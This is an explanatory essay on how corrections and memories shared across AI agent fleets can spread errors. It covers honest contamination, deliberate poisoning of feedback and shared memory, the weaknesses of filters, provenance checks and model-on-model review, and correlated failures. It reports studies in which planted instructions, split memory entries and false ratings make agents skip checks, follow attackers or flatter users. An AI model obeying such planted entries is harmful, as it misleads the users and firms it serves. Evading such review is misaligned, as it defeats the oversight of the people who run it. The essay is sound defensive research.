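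A preference may also last longer than a false fact. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted false facts, preferences and other instructions in Llama-3.1-8B's input, then continued the conversation on other subjects. After ten turns, the model still followed a planted preference, such as always recommending Python, in 10 of 10 trials. It used a planted sign-off in 9 trials at first but in only 1 by the tenth turn. It never accepted that Lyon is the capital of France.

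This is probably because the model already knew the capital of France but had nothing to check a preference against. Such knowledge doesn't always protect a model, since two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-coder kept repeating false facts in a longer test. It would also help little with the clerk's remark about tax, because no model learns from its training whether the total on one firm's invoice includes tax. The agent has to look at the invoice to find out.

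Wang describes how cross-user contamination could also spread through a shared tool. If one agent sets the tool to write dates with the year first, a second agent that expects the month first gets its analysis wrong, even though the log records a successful run.

Ordinary conversation can also turn a passing preference into a lasting default. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory and instructions in text files. They ran it with four models in 350 simulated settings. In a fifth of these, the conversation consisted only of 24 turns of everyday requests. The rest also contained one planted instruction.

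After each conversation, the researchers scored the changes to each of the agent's files from 0 to 3 on three dangers: acting without permission, using tools too freely and skipping checks. They averaged the three scores for each file, multiplied the average by up to 3 according to the file's importance, and added the results together. The worst possible change to one important file scores 9. Routine conversations averaged between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model, and conversations with a planted instruction usually scored only slightly higher. Conversations based on real users' chats scored lower but still produced some risky changes.

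These scores measure what the agent wrote down, not what it later did. The scoring was also cautious, often flagging changes that human reviewers considered minor. But there is some evidence of the problem outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving agents and their users, and in 56 of them the agent had gradually drifted from its role or from what the user currently wanted. Most of the 56 involved agents with little autonomy, which usually drifted because they had adapted in ways the user had not asked for.

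Xu and colleagues also tested a defense in which three models review every change to the files and vote on whether to undo it. This cut the average harm score to 0.14 or less, but it also undid between 49% and 61% of harmless changes, which would annoy users. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes, which seems better for a personal agent. This would be harder in a shared store, because the person who confirms a preference may not be the one it affects.

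### Keeping preferences with their owners

The obvious remedy is personalization, in which the agent remembers each user's preferences and applies them only to that user. The chatty style shows how much this could be worth. If the company gave it only to the 70% who enjoy it, the average user would gain 0.7 instead of losing 2.3. It will sometimes misjudge people, of course. If it is wrong about a fraction *e* of each group, the average gain is

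0.7(1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10*e* = 0.7 − 3.7*e*,

which stays positive as long as *e* is below about 19%. If the company has to guess from a few thumbs-up, it may well do worse than that. It would be safer to leave the style off unless a user asks for it.

Personalization works best for preferences about form, such as length or date format. It works badly when a user prefers to be told they are right. Applying that preference only to the user who holds it protects other users, but that user gets an agent that agrees too easily.

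Even harmless-looking profiles can have this effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compares models' responses in debates with and without information about the user. On average, the responses written with a profile were more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Basic demographic information alone caused a large shift. More openness can be appropriate, since the user may be right, but a person's age or sex shouldn't make their argument more convincing.

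The effect varies between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models showed no significant change when the user expressed agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles to more agreement with users, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was poor at building profiles. The paper points out that a model can consider someone's political views and still present other perspectives. An invoice agent can likewise answer the clerk in one line and still say that the clerk is wrong about the tax.

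Personalized agents also diverge, so two people in the same accounts department may ask the same question and get different answers. Neither can easily tell whether the difference comes from the invoice, the wording or something saved in the agent's memory months ago. Testing is also harder, because the company can't try out every user's version. The susceptible 2% in the experiment by Williams and colleagues show how badly an agent can treat a few people while its overall scores look normal.

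Saving corrections privately can also hide a fault that affects every user. Suppose the agent leaves tax out of every total, and a thousand clerks each tell it to include tax. If it saves each correction as a personal preference, the totals are fixed for those clerks, but every new user still encounters the fault and the company doesn't notice it. This mistake is easy to make, as Microsoft's system classified its own rule about tax as a personal preference. A company could detect such faults by counting how many users have stated the same preference, even if it applies each preference only to the user who stated it.

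## Deliberate poisoning of feedback and shared memory

Counting how many users want the same change is informative only if they are different people who mean what they say. A supplier that wants its invoices paid without checks could open a hundred accounts and complain from each one that the agent is too strict. Deliberately corrupting feedback like this is called poisoning. Unlike honest contamination, which harms later users by accident, poisoning lets an attacker choose the most harmful entry and try again if it fails.

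An ordinary user can ask an agent questions, rate its answers, correct it and give it documents to read. Any of these can affect other people if the company learns from them, even though the user can't change the model's weights, edit its instructions or read other people's private memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that work through ordinary questions to an agent. It also describes attacks that work through a web page the agent happens to visit, and these don't require an account. Businesses have tried something similar for profit. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had used hidden prompts on web pages to manipulate AI recommendations.

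### False ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how far one dishonest user could change a model by rating its answers. The attacker wrote the prompts and gave the ratings, but the model wrote every answer, so the attacker had to get it to produce a false statement some of the time and reward it when it did. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 such examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

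One of the false statements described an invented animal. When given a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after it, and 65% after a stronger version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed around 60%, so a company watching only overall scores would probably not have noticed the attack.

Honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before training and about 81% afterwards. With 10,000 ordinary examples in the training data, it still chose it 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract the shift. If they are right, poisoning a large service may not take many more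 false ratings than poisoning a small one.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false facts. It was easier to make the model write insecure code. After training with the original 200 poisoned examples, it left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to teach it something new. An attacker may therefore find it easier to make an agent skip a check than to make it state a particular falsehood.

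Zephyr-7B is small and old, and the researchers could not test the safeguards that companies apply to real feedback. With a second training method, they report false statements in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. This looks much weaker than the main result, though they call it comparable.

Other studies also differ on how many false ratings an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds examples may need many of them, and a newer attack that succeeds by reversing a few carefully chosen ratings. The proof seems closer to an ordinary user's situation, because such a user can add ratings but can't reverse other people's.

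### One poisoned entry in memory

Shared memory may be easier to poison than a model's weights, because a single entry can be enough. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of 3 to 35 tasks in office software, travel booking, banking or Slack. During the first task, they added an instruction to something the agent read, such as a message or document. They did not interfere again, so the instruction could affect later tasks only through the agent's memory.

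They measured four things:

- **Stored:** the share of runs in which at least part of the instruction was in memory after the first task.
- **Retrieved:** the share of later tasks for which the memory system returned at least part of it.
- **Tasks affected:** the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.
- **Runs affected:** the share of runs in which this happened at least once.

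The table shows results for five memory systems used with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The first figure in each cell is for a plain instruction, and the second is for one that another model refined by trial and error.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
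| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

The differences come partly from how each system handles text. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from a session, and the model sometimes leaves out the instruction. Graphiti stores a full record but returns only short facts about how things are related, and these can omit the instruction. A-MEM searches notes on past sessions, and Memora can follow links back to the original text, so both return the instruction more often.

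An agent that obeys the instruction may also record what it did, creating a new poisoned entry. With A-MEM and the plain instruction, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved any poisoned entry retrieved at least one of these new ones. Deleting the original entry would not have removed them.

The attack was weaker when agents switched between kinds of work and began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory. The refined instruction affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora it still took effect at least once in 45% of runs, which could be enough for an attacker who wants a single payment.

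Each agent in this experiment had its own memory, but poisoning a shared store could affect anyone's tasks. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, so the settings that help a fleet learn quickly may also expose it to attack.

### Entries that are harmless alone

An attacker can also divide a harmful message among several entries. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible remarks about a company's computer systems that together direct an agent to a server the attacker controls. A reviewer who reads the remarks one at a time has little reason to reject any.

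Gao and colleagues tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three types. Without defenses, the models gave the attacker's intended answer 45% of the time when a single entry was openly harmful, 52% when entries were harmful only in combination, and 77% when entries stayed dormant until a particular situation arose. Stronger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 67% of all cases, compared with 61% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

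Checking each new entry for consistency before storing it reduced the three rates to 5%, 23% and 28%. The check worked best on openly harmful entries because their harm was immediately apparent. Combined attacks work only if the agent retrieves all the parts together. Under such checks, 39% of these attacks got into memory but failed at retrieval. When the agent did retrieve every part, they caused the harmful answer 84% of the time.

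A combination of defenses cut the attacks' overall success rate from 63% to 11% and barely affected accuracy on normal tasks. However, an attacker who can keep trying would still succeed fairly often.

### Content filters

Many filters look for hidden instructions, so they can miss a false correction that contains none. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis's filter caught 83% of instructions hidden in other content. But when Karunanidhi added 360 plain false statements to the memory, about 1.2% of its contents, the filter rejected none of them, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

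A better filter of the same kind would probably not have helped. "Orders below 5,000 need no signature" looks like an ordinary sentence whether or not it is true, and only somebody who knows the firm's rules can tell if it is. Checking an entry against its cited source brings in outside information, but this fails if the source is also false.

Filters can also miss harm that a summary has made less obvious. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) simulated 200 online discussions twice, once with a hostile first participant and once with a constructive one. The other agents were not instructed to be hostile. They read the message they were answering and a running summary of the discussion.

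Software scored the text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Every summary passed a filter set at 0.5, but later messages still averaged 0.141 in the hostile discussions and 0.001 in the others. Some of this difference came from the messages that agents read directly, but a gap of 0.097 remained when they could read only the summary, which had removed the insults but kept the sense of conflict.

Rewriting toxic summaries reduced the gap only from 0.140 to 0.086. Cleaning each message before the agents read or summarized it almost eliminated the gap. These results are for GPT-4o mini, an older model. The gap was only about 0.015 with Llama 3.1 8B, so its size depends heavily on the model. Hostility also differs from a false correction, but a summary of many corrections could similarly drop a planted correction's suspicious wording but keep its effect.

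### Limits on accounts and agreement among users

A company can limit how much any one account contributes. If an attack takes 200 ratings and each account can contribute five to a training run, the attacker needs 40 accounts. This makes the attack harder if each account requires a payment or a verified phone number, but makes little difference if accounts are free and need no verification. The limit also restricts honest experts who have many useful corrections to make.

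The company can instead wait until several independent users agree on a correction. Fake accounts defeat this too, unless the company can tell that one person controls them. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that repeated entries from untrusted sources should not count as confirmation of each other. That stops fake accounts from confirming each other's entries, but in a public fleet it could also stop thousands of honest strangers from confirming a real fault.

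Copying is hard to detect even when nobody is trying to hide it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents share what they read in fictional scenarios. The researchers compared rules for admitting claims to shared memory, then asked another agent questions that it had to answer from that memory alone.

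Three rules were designed to count only independent sources. They blocked exact copies of a false claim, but reworded copies led to a false final answer in 65% to 72% of tests. The rules also admitted only 5% to 13% of true claims, compared with 12% to 31% of false ones. Even a rule given a perfect record of who had copied whom admitted 95% of false claims that two sources made independently, because independent sources can make the same mistake.

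Agents can create false agreement by themselves. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 5 agents from reading the shared memory, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per run, down from 8.3. The agents had made most of their claims after reading that memory, so a company that counted those claims as new evidence might count one person's statement several times.

Storing a true claim beside a false one made the answering agent less likely to repeat the false one. With no competing true claim in memory, the agent repeated the false claim at least 97% of the time. With one true and one false claim, it gave the false answer alone 15% of the time. This rose to 42% when there were three or more false claims against the true one, so an attacker with many accounts could still overwhelm an honest user's objection.

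### Permissions and provenance

A company can let agents read a shared store but let only approved people write to it. Lin and colleagues propose that every entry have an authenticated source and pass an authorization check. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a system that is stricter about moving an entry from private to shared memory than about retrieving one. The system also tracks how trustworthy each agent has been, although the current version resets that record when it reloads saved memory.

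An entry written with permission can still be false, and attackers can misuse someone else's permission. Suppose a supplier puts a false rule in an invoice and a clerk's agent saves it. The store would record a write from the clerk's session, although the clerk never stated the rule. The provenance record therefore has to identify the supplier as the source of the text.

The record of where information came from also has to survive rewriting, because an agent's summary of an untrusted document can look like the agent's own conclusion, and a trusted tool can repeat false text it received. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes treating anything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted until independent evidence confirms it.

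Even accurate provenance is difficult to use. Aegis gives each entry a score that combines its similarity to the question with the trustworthiness of the channel it came through. If other factors are equal, a false entry from an untrusted channel outranks a true one from a trusted channel when

Δ*s* > *w*ₜΔ*τ*/*w*ₛ.

Here Δ*s* is the false entry's advantage in similarity, Δ*τ* is its disadvantage in trust, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are their weights. With Aegis's default weights, the threshold was 0.175. Karunanidhi's false entries had a similarity advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the defense made almost no difference.

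Raising the threshold to 0.54 increased accuracy under attack from 32% to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the attack and labeled the true evidence as untrusted. With the stronger weighting, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, because the agent never retrieved that evidence. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much untrusted text an agent can retrieve at once instead of lowering that text's score, but has not tested this.

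This problem is especially serious for user corrections, because true and false ones usually arrive through the same channel. Provenance tracking would have to distinguish between people, for example by recording whose earlier corrections proved right. An attacker could still earn trust by submitting accurate corrections before submitting false ones.

### Testing for changed answers

A company can also ask the old and new versions of an agent the same questions and investigate any answers that change. General tests are a poor source of questions, because the model in *LLM Hypnosis* kept its overall score while learning falsehoods. The company can choose better questions by looking at the feedback. For example, if 200 ratings suddenly concern one obscure animal, it can ask both versions about that animal.

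Whether a test detects poisoning also depends on the form of its questions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, multiple-choice questions revealed false beliefs that rarely appeared in open answers, while insecure coding habits were easy to see in the programs the model wrote. Both kinds of test may miss a dormant entry that affects only, say, an agent's month-end report.

An honest correction is also meant to change answers, so someone still has to decide whether the new answer is right. For the clerk's signature rule, that would mean asking the firm.

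### Why human reporting systems faced less poisoning

Human reporting systems can receive false reports too. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System accepts reports from anyone. James Laidler, a doctor who wanted to show how little the reports were checked, reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the report entered the database. A staff member noticed it, contacted him and removed it with his permission. A false report of a plausible symptom, such as a headache, would probably have gone unnoticed.

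NASA's lessons database and the nuclear industry's reporting program were less exposed to deliberate poisoning. Their contributors were employees or member companies that the organization could identify, question and punish. INPO's teams also visited the plants, where they could check a report against the equipment and the accounts of the people who ran it. Managers and companies still had reasons to play down their own mistakes, but they were more likely to withhold or slant a report than to invent one.

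Expert review made an attack harder because the attacker had to get a false lesson past someone who knew the subject. At NASA, several officials also had to approve a lesson before publication. An attacker who succeeded would still have gained little, because so few managers used the lessons. The same attack is more rewarding when agents retrieve and follow lessons automatically.

Naming contributors can discourage candor, as when some NASA managers kept quiet about mistakes to protect their careers. NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation offers a compromise. Analysts know who sent a report and can phone that person with questions, then remove the name before adding the report to the public database.

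A company whose agents serve only its own staff could do much the same, because employees already have verified accounts and colleagues who understand their work. A public service would find it much harder, because it may not know who its users are and could not phone everyone who corrects an agent.

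## Why shared corrections make agents fail together

Every agent that adopts a bad correction can make the same mistake on the same day, whether the correction comes from an attacker or an honest clerk. This is correlated failure, in which many agents fail together because of a shared cause. It can happen even if sharing corrections doesn't change the average number of failures.

Suppose a company runs *N* agents, and each fails on a given day with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' failures. It is 0 if one agent's failure tells the company nothing about another's, and 1 if the two always fail together. The average number of failures is *Np* whatever the value of *r*. Each agent adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs adds *rp*(1 − *p*), so the variance of the number of failures is

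*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the average is 10 failures a day, whatever the correlation *r* between failures. The standard deviation is about 3 when *r* is 0, 32 when *r* is 0.1 and 99 when *r* is 1. If failures are independent, the company can expect between 4 and 16 on most days. If they are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 agents fail on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

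A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem. The share of agents that fail varies less as the fleet grows if failures are independent, but if any two agents' failures have correlation *r*, the standard deviation of that share never falls below √(*rp*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the average failure rate. For *r* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.01, this is about 3 percentage points, three times the average failure rate.

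The earlier formula for deciding when to spread a correction compares average benefit with average harm, so it doesn't depend on *r*. It gives the same result whether 1,000 failures happen on one day or 10 happen each day for 100 days. But an accounts department that can sort out 10 wrongly held orders in a morning may need weeks to sort out 1,000.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to a security program crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The program, Falcon, watches for attacks on customers' computers. Its maker, CrowdStrike, sends out new detection rules between full releases, as data that the installed program reads rather than as new code.

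CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the code that supplied values for comparison provided only 20. At first this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value.

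On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, and one required a specific match in field 21. When Falcon tried to get a 21st value, it read past the end of the list into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases for the new type had a wildcard in field 21, as did the first rules that customers received. The program that checked new rules before release was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule but did not test each later rule inside the software that would read it.

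The company sent such rules to all its customers at once to respond quickly to new attacks. A spare Windows computer running Falcon did not protect a customer, just as an identical backup did not protect Ariane 5. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and macOS computers were unaffected because they did not use the file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others still had it on their disks. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, to catch malware that does the same, so many computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often one computer at a time. The number of Windows computers running Falcon did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until July 29. The remaining gap was within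 the normal weekly variation.

A shared correction resembles that file in that it changes what agents do without changing the model, so a company may be tempted to test it less thoroughly than a new model. Agents should be easier to repair than crashed computers, since most can read a corrected entry at their next session, but someone still has to undo the mistakes they made before then.

### Different models with similar mistakes

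A company could try to reduce correlated failure by using models from different makers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models make different mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, which covered 349 models and had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

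Models from the same company made more of the same errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same tendency, so better models may not make more varied mistakes.

Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that their model ranks highest. With 20 employers choosing models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error. But when models make correlated mistakes, the same people can be wrongly rejected repeatedly, and they then gain little from trying another employer.

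Newer models also make similar mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models from nine families, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The correlation may be higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

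Even an accurate measure of the correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to work out how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. But if either one or all three are always wrong, with each of the four possible combinations equally likely, all three are wrong on one question in four, even though the correlation between each pair is still zero.

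Chen found such a gap in practice. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test, whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Still, a company that measures only the correlations between pairs of agents could badly underestimate the risk that all of them fail together.

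Voting can't help when every model is wrong, and it often fails even when one is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably select it.

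### One model checking another

Several of the systems described earlier use one model to write a rule and another to approve it. The second model is most useful if it recognizes the first one's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyze how often both accept the same false claim. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, then both accept a share

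*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false rules. If their errors are independent, 1% of false rules get past both. In one test, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those correlations, 4.2% of false rules would get past two models of the same family, and 3.3% would get past two models of different families. If the second model came from the same family but accepted only 5% of false rules, and the correlation stayed at 0.36, 2.9% would get past both. So a more accurate checker from the same family can be better than a less accurate one from another.

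Their measurements support this. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. With both methods, using different families made the errors less correlated, but only with the first did it reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted.

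Adding more checkers brings little improvement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that *k* such judges are worth is

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

where the bracket is the same as in the variance formula. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6. At this correlation, the panel of three models that voted on changes to OpenClaw's memory would be worth about 1.7.

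Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. A user's correction can be ambiguous too, and several models may read it in the same unintended way.

A shared assumption can also affect later tests. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. For example, a model that treats tax as a required part of every invoice total may approve a rule based on that assumption, then give high marks to agents that follow the rule.

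Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that can expose some shared errors without an answer key. A company asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this total includes tax" and "this total excludes tax". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. On models' written answers, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose the rest, because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

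Giving the checker different evidence probably helps more than choosing a different model. The first model might have only the clerk's remark, while the checker also has the invoice or the firm's accounting policy. The checker could still misread these documents, but it wouldn't have to rely on the same guess about what the clerk meant.

### A shared code that stops improving

Rapid sharing also has a slower cost. If every agent adopts a rule, the company has no agents left whose results could show that a different rule works better. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a simulation of this problem in an organization whose members learn from a shared code of beliefs while the code learns from them. It works as follows:

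1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1.
2. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The code starts with no opinions.
3. In each round, a person who disagrees with one of the code's opinions adopts it with probability *p*₁.
4. The code learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree with it on a fact outnumber those who agree by *k*, it adopts the majority's view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)*ᵏ*.

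Eventually everyone's beliefs match the code on every fact, including the facts that are wrong in the code. Nobody can then correct those errors, because the code is updated only from the beliefs of people who disagree with it.

The code was most accurate in the end when it learned quickly from people and they learned slowly from it. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact and six people are right. If each person adopts the code's error with probability 0.9, on average fewer than one of the six is still right after one round. If the probability is 0.1, more than five are, so the code has much longer to learn from them. Each person gains by copying the code, which is usually more accurate than they are, but the organization loses the correct beliefs that the copying replaces.

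A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average speed. Before everyone agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge but the fast learners benefited most from it, so people have little reason to volunteer to learn slowly. A company that runs a fleet of agents can avoid this problem by deciding which agents receive a new rule.

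March also gave each fact a 2% chance of changing in every round. The code's accuracy rose at first, then fell until it was no better than guessing. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced 10% of the people in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them correctly disagreed with the code.

In an agent fleet, the shared memory or instructions correspond to the code. A fleet that applies each new rule at the next session resembles the fast learners. New users could act as the newcomers, provided the agent listens when they object to a shared rule. In the earlier experiments, agents often failed to follow stored corrections, which suggests that fleets also keep some variety by accident.

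The simulation overstates the value of variety in one respect, because nobody in it observes reality directly. A real agent that holds up an order may soon hear from an angry customer, even if every other agent makes the same mistake. But the simulation also makes learning easier, because it identifies whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's, while a company has to guess which users to believe. It also has only one reality to learn, whereas firms have different rules about signatures and tax.

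### How much communication is best

The number of connections between people can affect how quickly they discard a good idea. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. The new one is better, but the researchers estimate the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two more optimistic researchers try it, and both happen to get discouraging results.

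If all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%. Everyone returns to the old treatment, so nobody collects the evidence that would show their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have been 56% and they would have kept experimenting.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in various networks. Groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better treatment, because a run of bad luck affected only a few people and others kept testing the new treatment. These groups also took longer to settle, because good news spread slowly too.

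Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that having fewer connections helps only when the problem is very hard. In the original simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. When the researchers widened this gap, gave people more data in each round or enlarged the group, the advantage disappeared and fewer connections only slowed learning. A large fleet may therefore have little reason to delay a correction that thousands of similar tasks can test. Fewer connections are more likely to help with rare tasks whose results are hard to interpret.

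David Lazer and Allan Friedman also reported that poorly connected groups had an advantage in a 2007 simulation. Their simulated people searched for good solutions to a complex problem and copied better ones from their contacts. Well-connected groups improved faster at first but did worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the same solution and stopped looking for others.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in a 2012 experiment with real people. Groups of 16 spent 15 rounds searching a hidden map for the highest payoff, and each person could see the choices of three others. Groups scored higher when information could spread through fewer intermediaries. Mason and Watts thought this was because people copied each other only partly and imprecisely, which kept enough variety in the group. But *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, an experiment in a data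 science competition, supports Lazer and Friedman. In every trial, the groups whose networks spread information less efficiently found better solutions.

How people use what they learn from others explains some of this disagreement. Barkoczi and Galesic's *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* shows that well-connected groups do better than poorly connected ones if people copy the most common solution, but worse if they copy the best one. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson's *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) compares copying with collaboration, in which people use each other's skills to find new options. In their simulations, poorly connected groups did better than fully connected ones when people only copied, but worse when they collaborated. On complex problems, copying raised the average quality of solutions but made the group's best solution worse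 than if everyone had worked alone.

An agent that adopts another user's rule is copying, but it comes closer to collaborating if it learns that "a user at one firm found tax missing from a total" and checks its own invoice. The simulations weren't about corrections, but they suggest sharing observations could preserve more variety than sharing finished rules.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tested groups of 16 AI agents on Mason and Watts's task. With the standard instructions, the agents tended to start from the center of the map, and the network made no significant difference to their scores. Adding one sentence that told agents to choose their first location at random improved scores by more than three times the estimated difference between the eight networks. Well-connected groups then did significantly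 better than less connected ones, as in the human experiment.

All these agents used the same model, so limiting their communication could not make up for their similar starting points. They needed a reason to try different things. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents produced more varied research proposals when they wrote separately before sharing ideas, with only modest differences in judged quality.

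### When uniform behavior is better

Variety makes a fleet harder to inspect and repair, because a company has to check each version of an agent separately. After the crash, CrowdStrike changed one shared tool to check that no other type of rule had the same mismatch. Fixing the installed software took more work, because the company had to adapt the fix for every affected Windows version of Falcon. March also notes that standard methods make performance more reliable. They can remove the worst results, and sometimes the best ones.

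A shared fix can be worthwhile even if it makes the remaining failures perfectly correlated. Suppose a fix reduces each agent's chance of failing from 1% to 0.1% a day. Before the fix, 1,000 agents fail independently, averaging 10 failures a day. Afterwards, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000, so the average falls to 1 a day. The fix is worth making unless 1,000 simultaneous failures do more than ten times as much harm as 1,000 separate ones.

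Agents that share a wrong correction could easily do serious harm if they order medicines for every hospital in a region, because no hospital would have spare supplies to lend. The harm might be much smaller if the agents add tax to invoice totals by mistake. A thousand identical complaints would attract attention quickly, and one program might correct all the records. By contrast, a fault in a single agent could go unnoticed for months, and fixing it would help nobody else.

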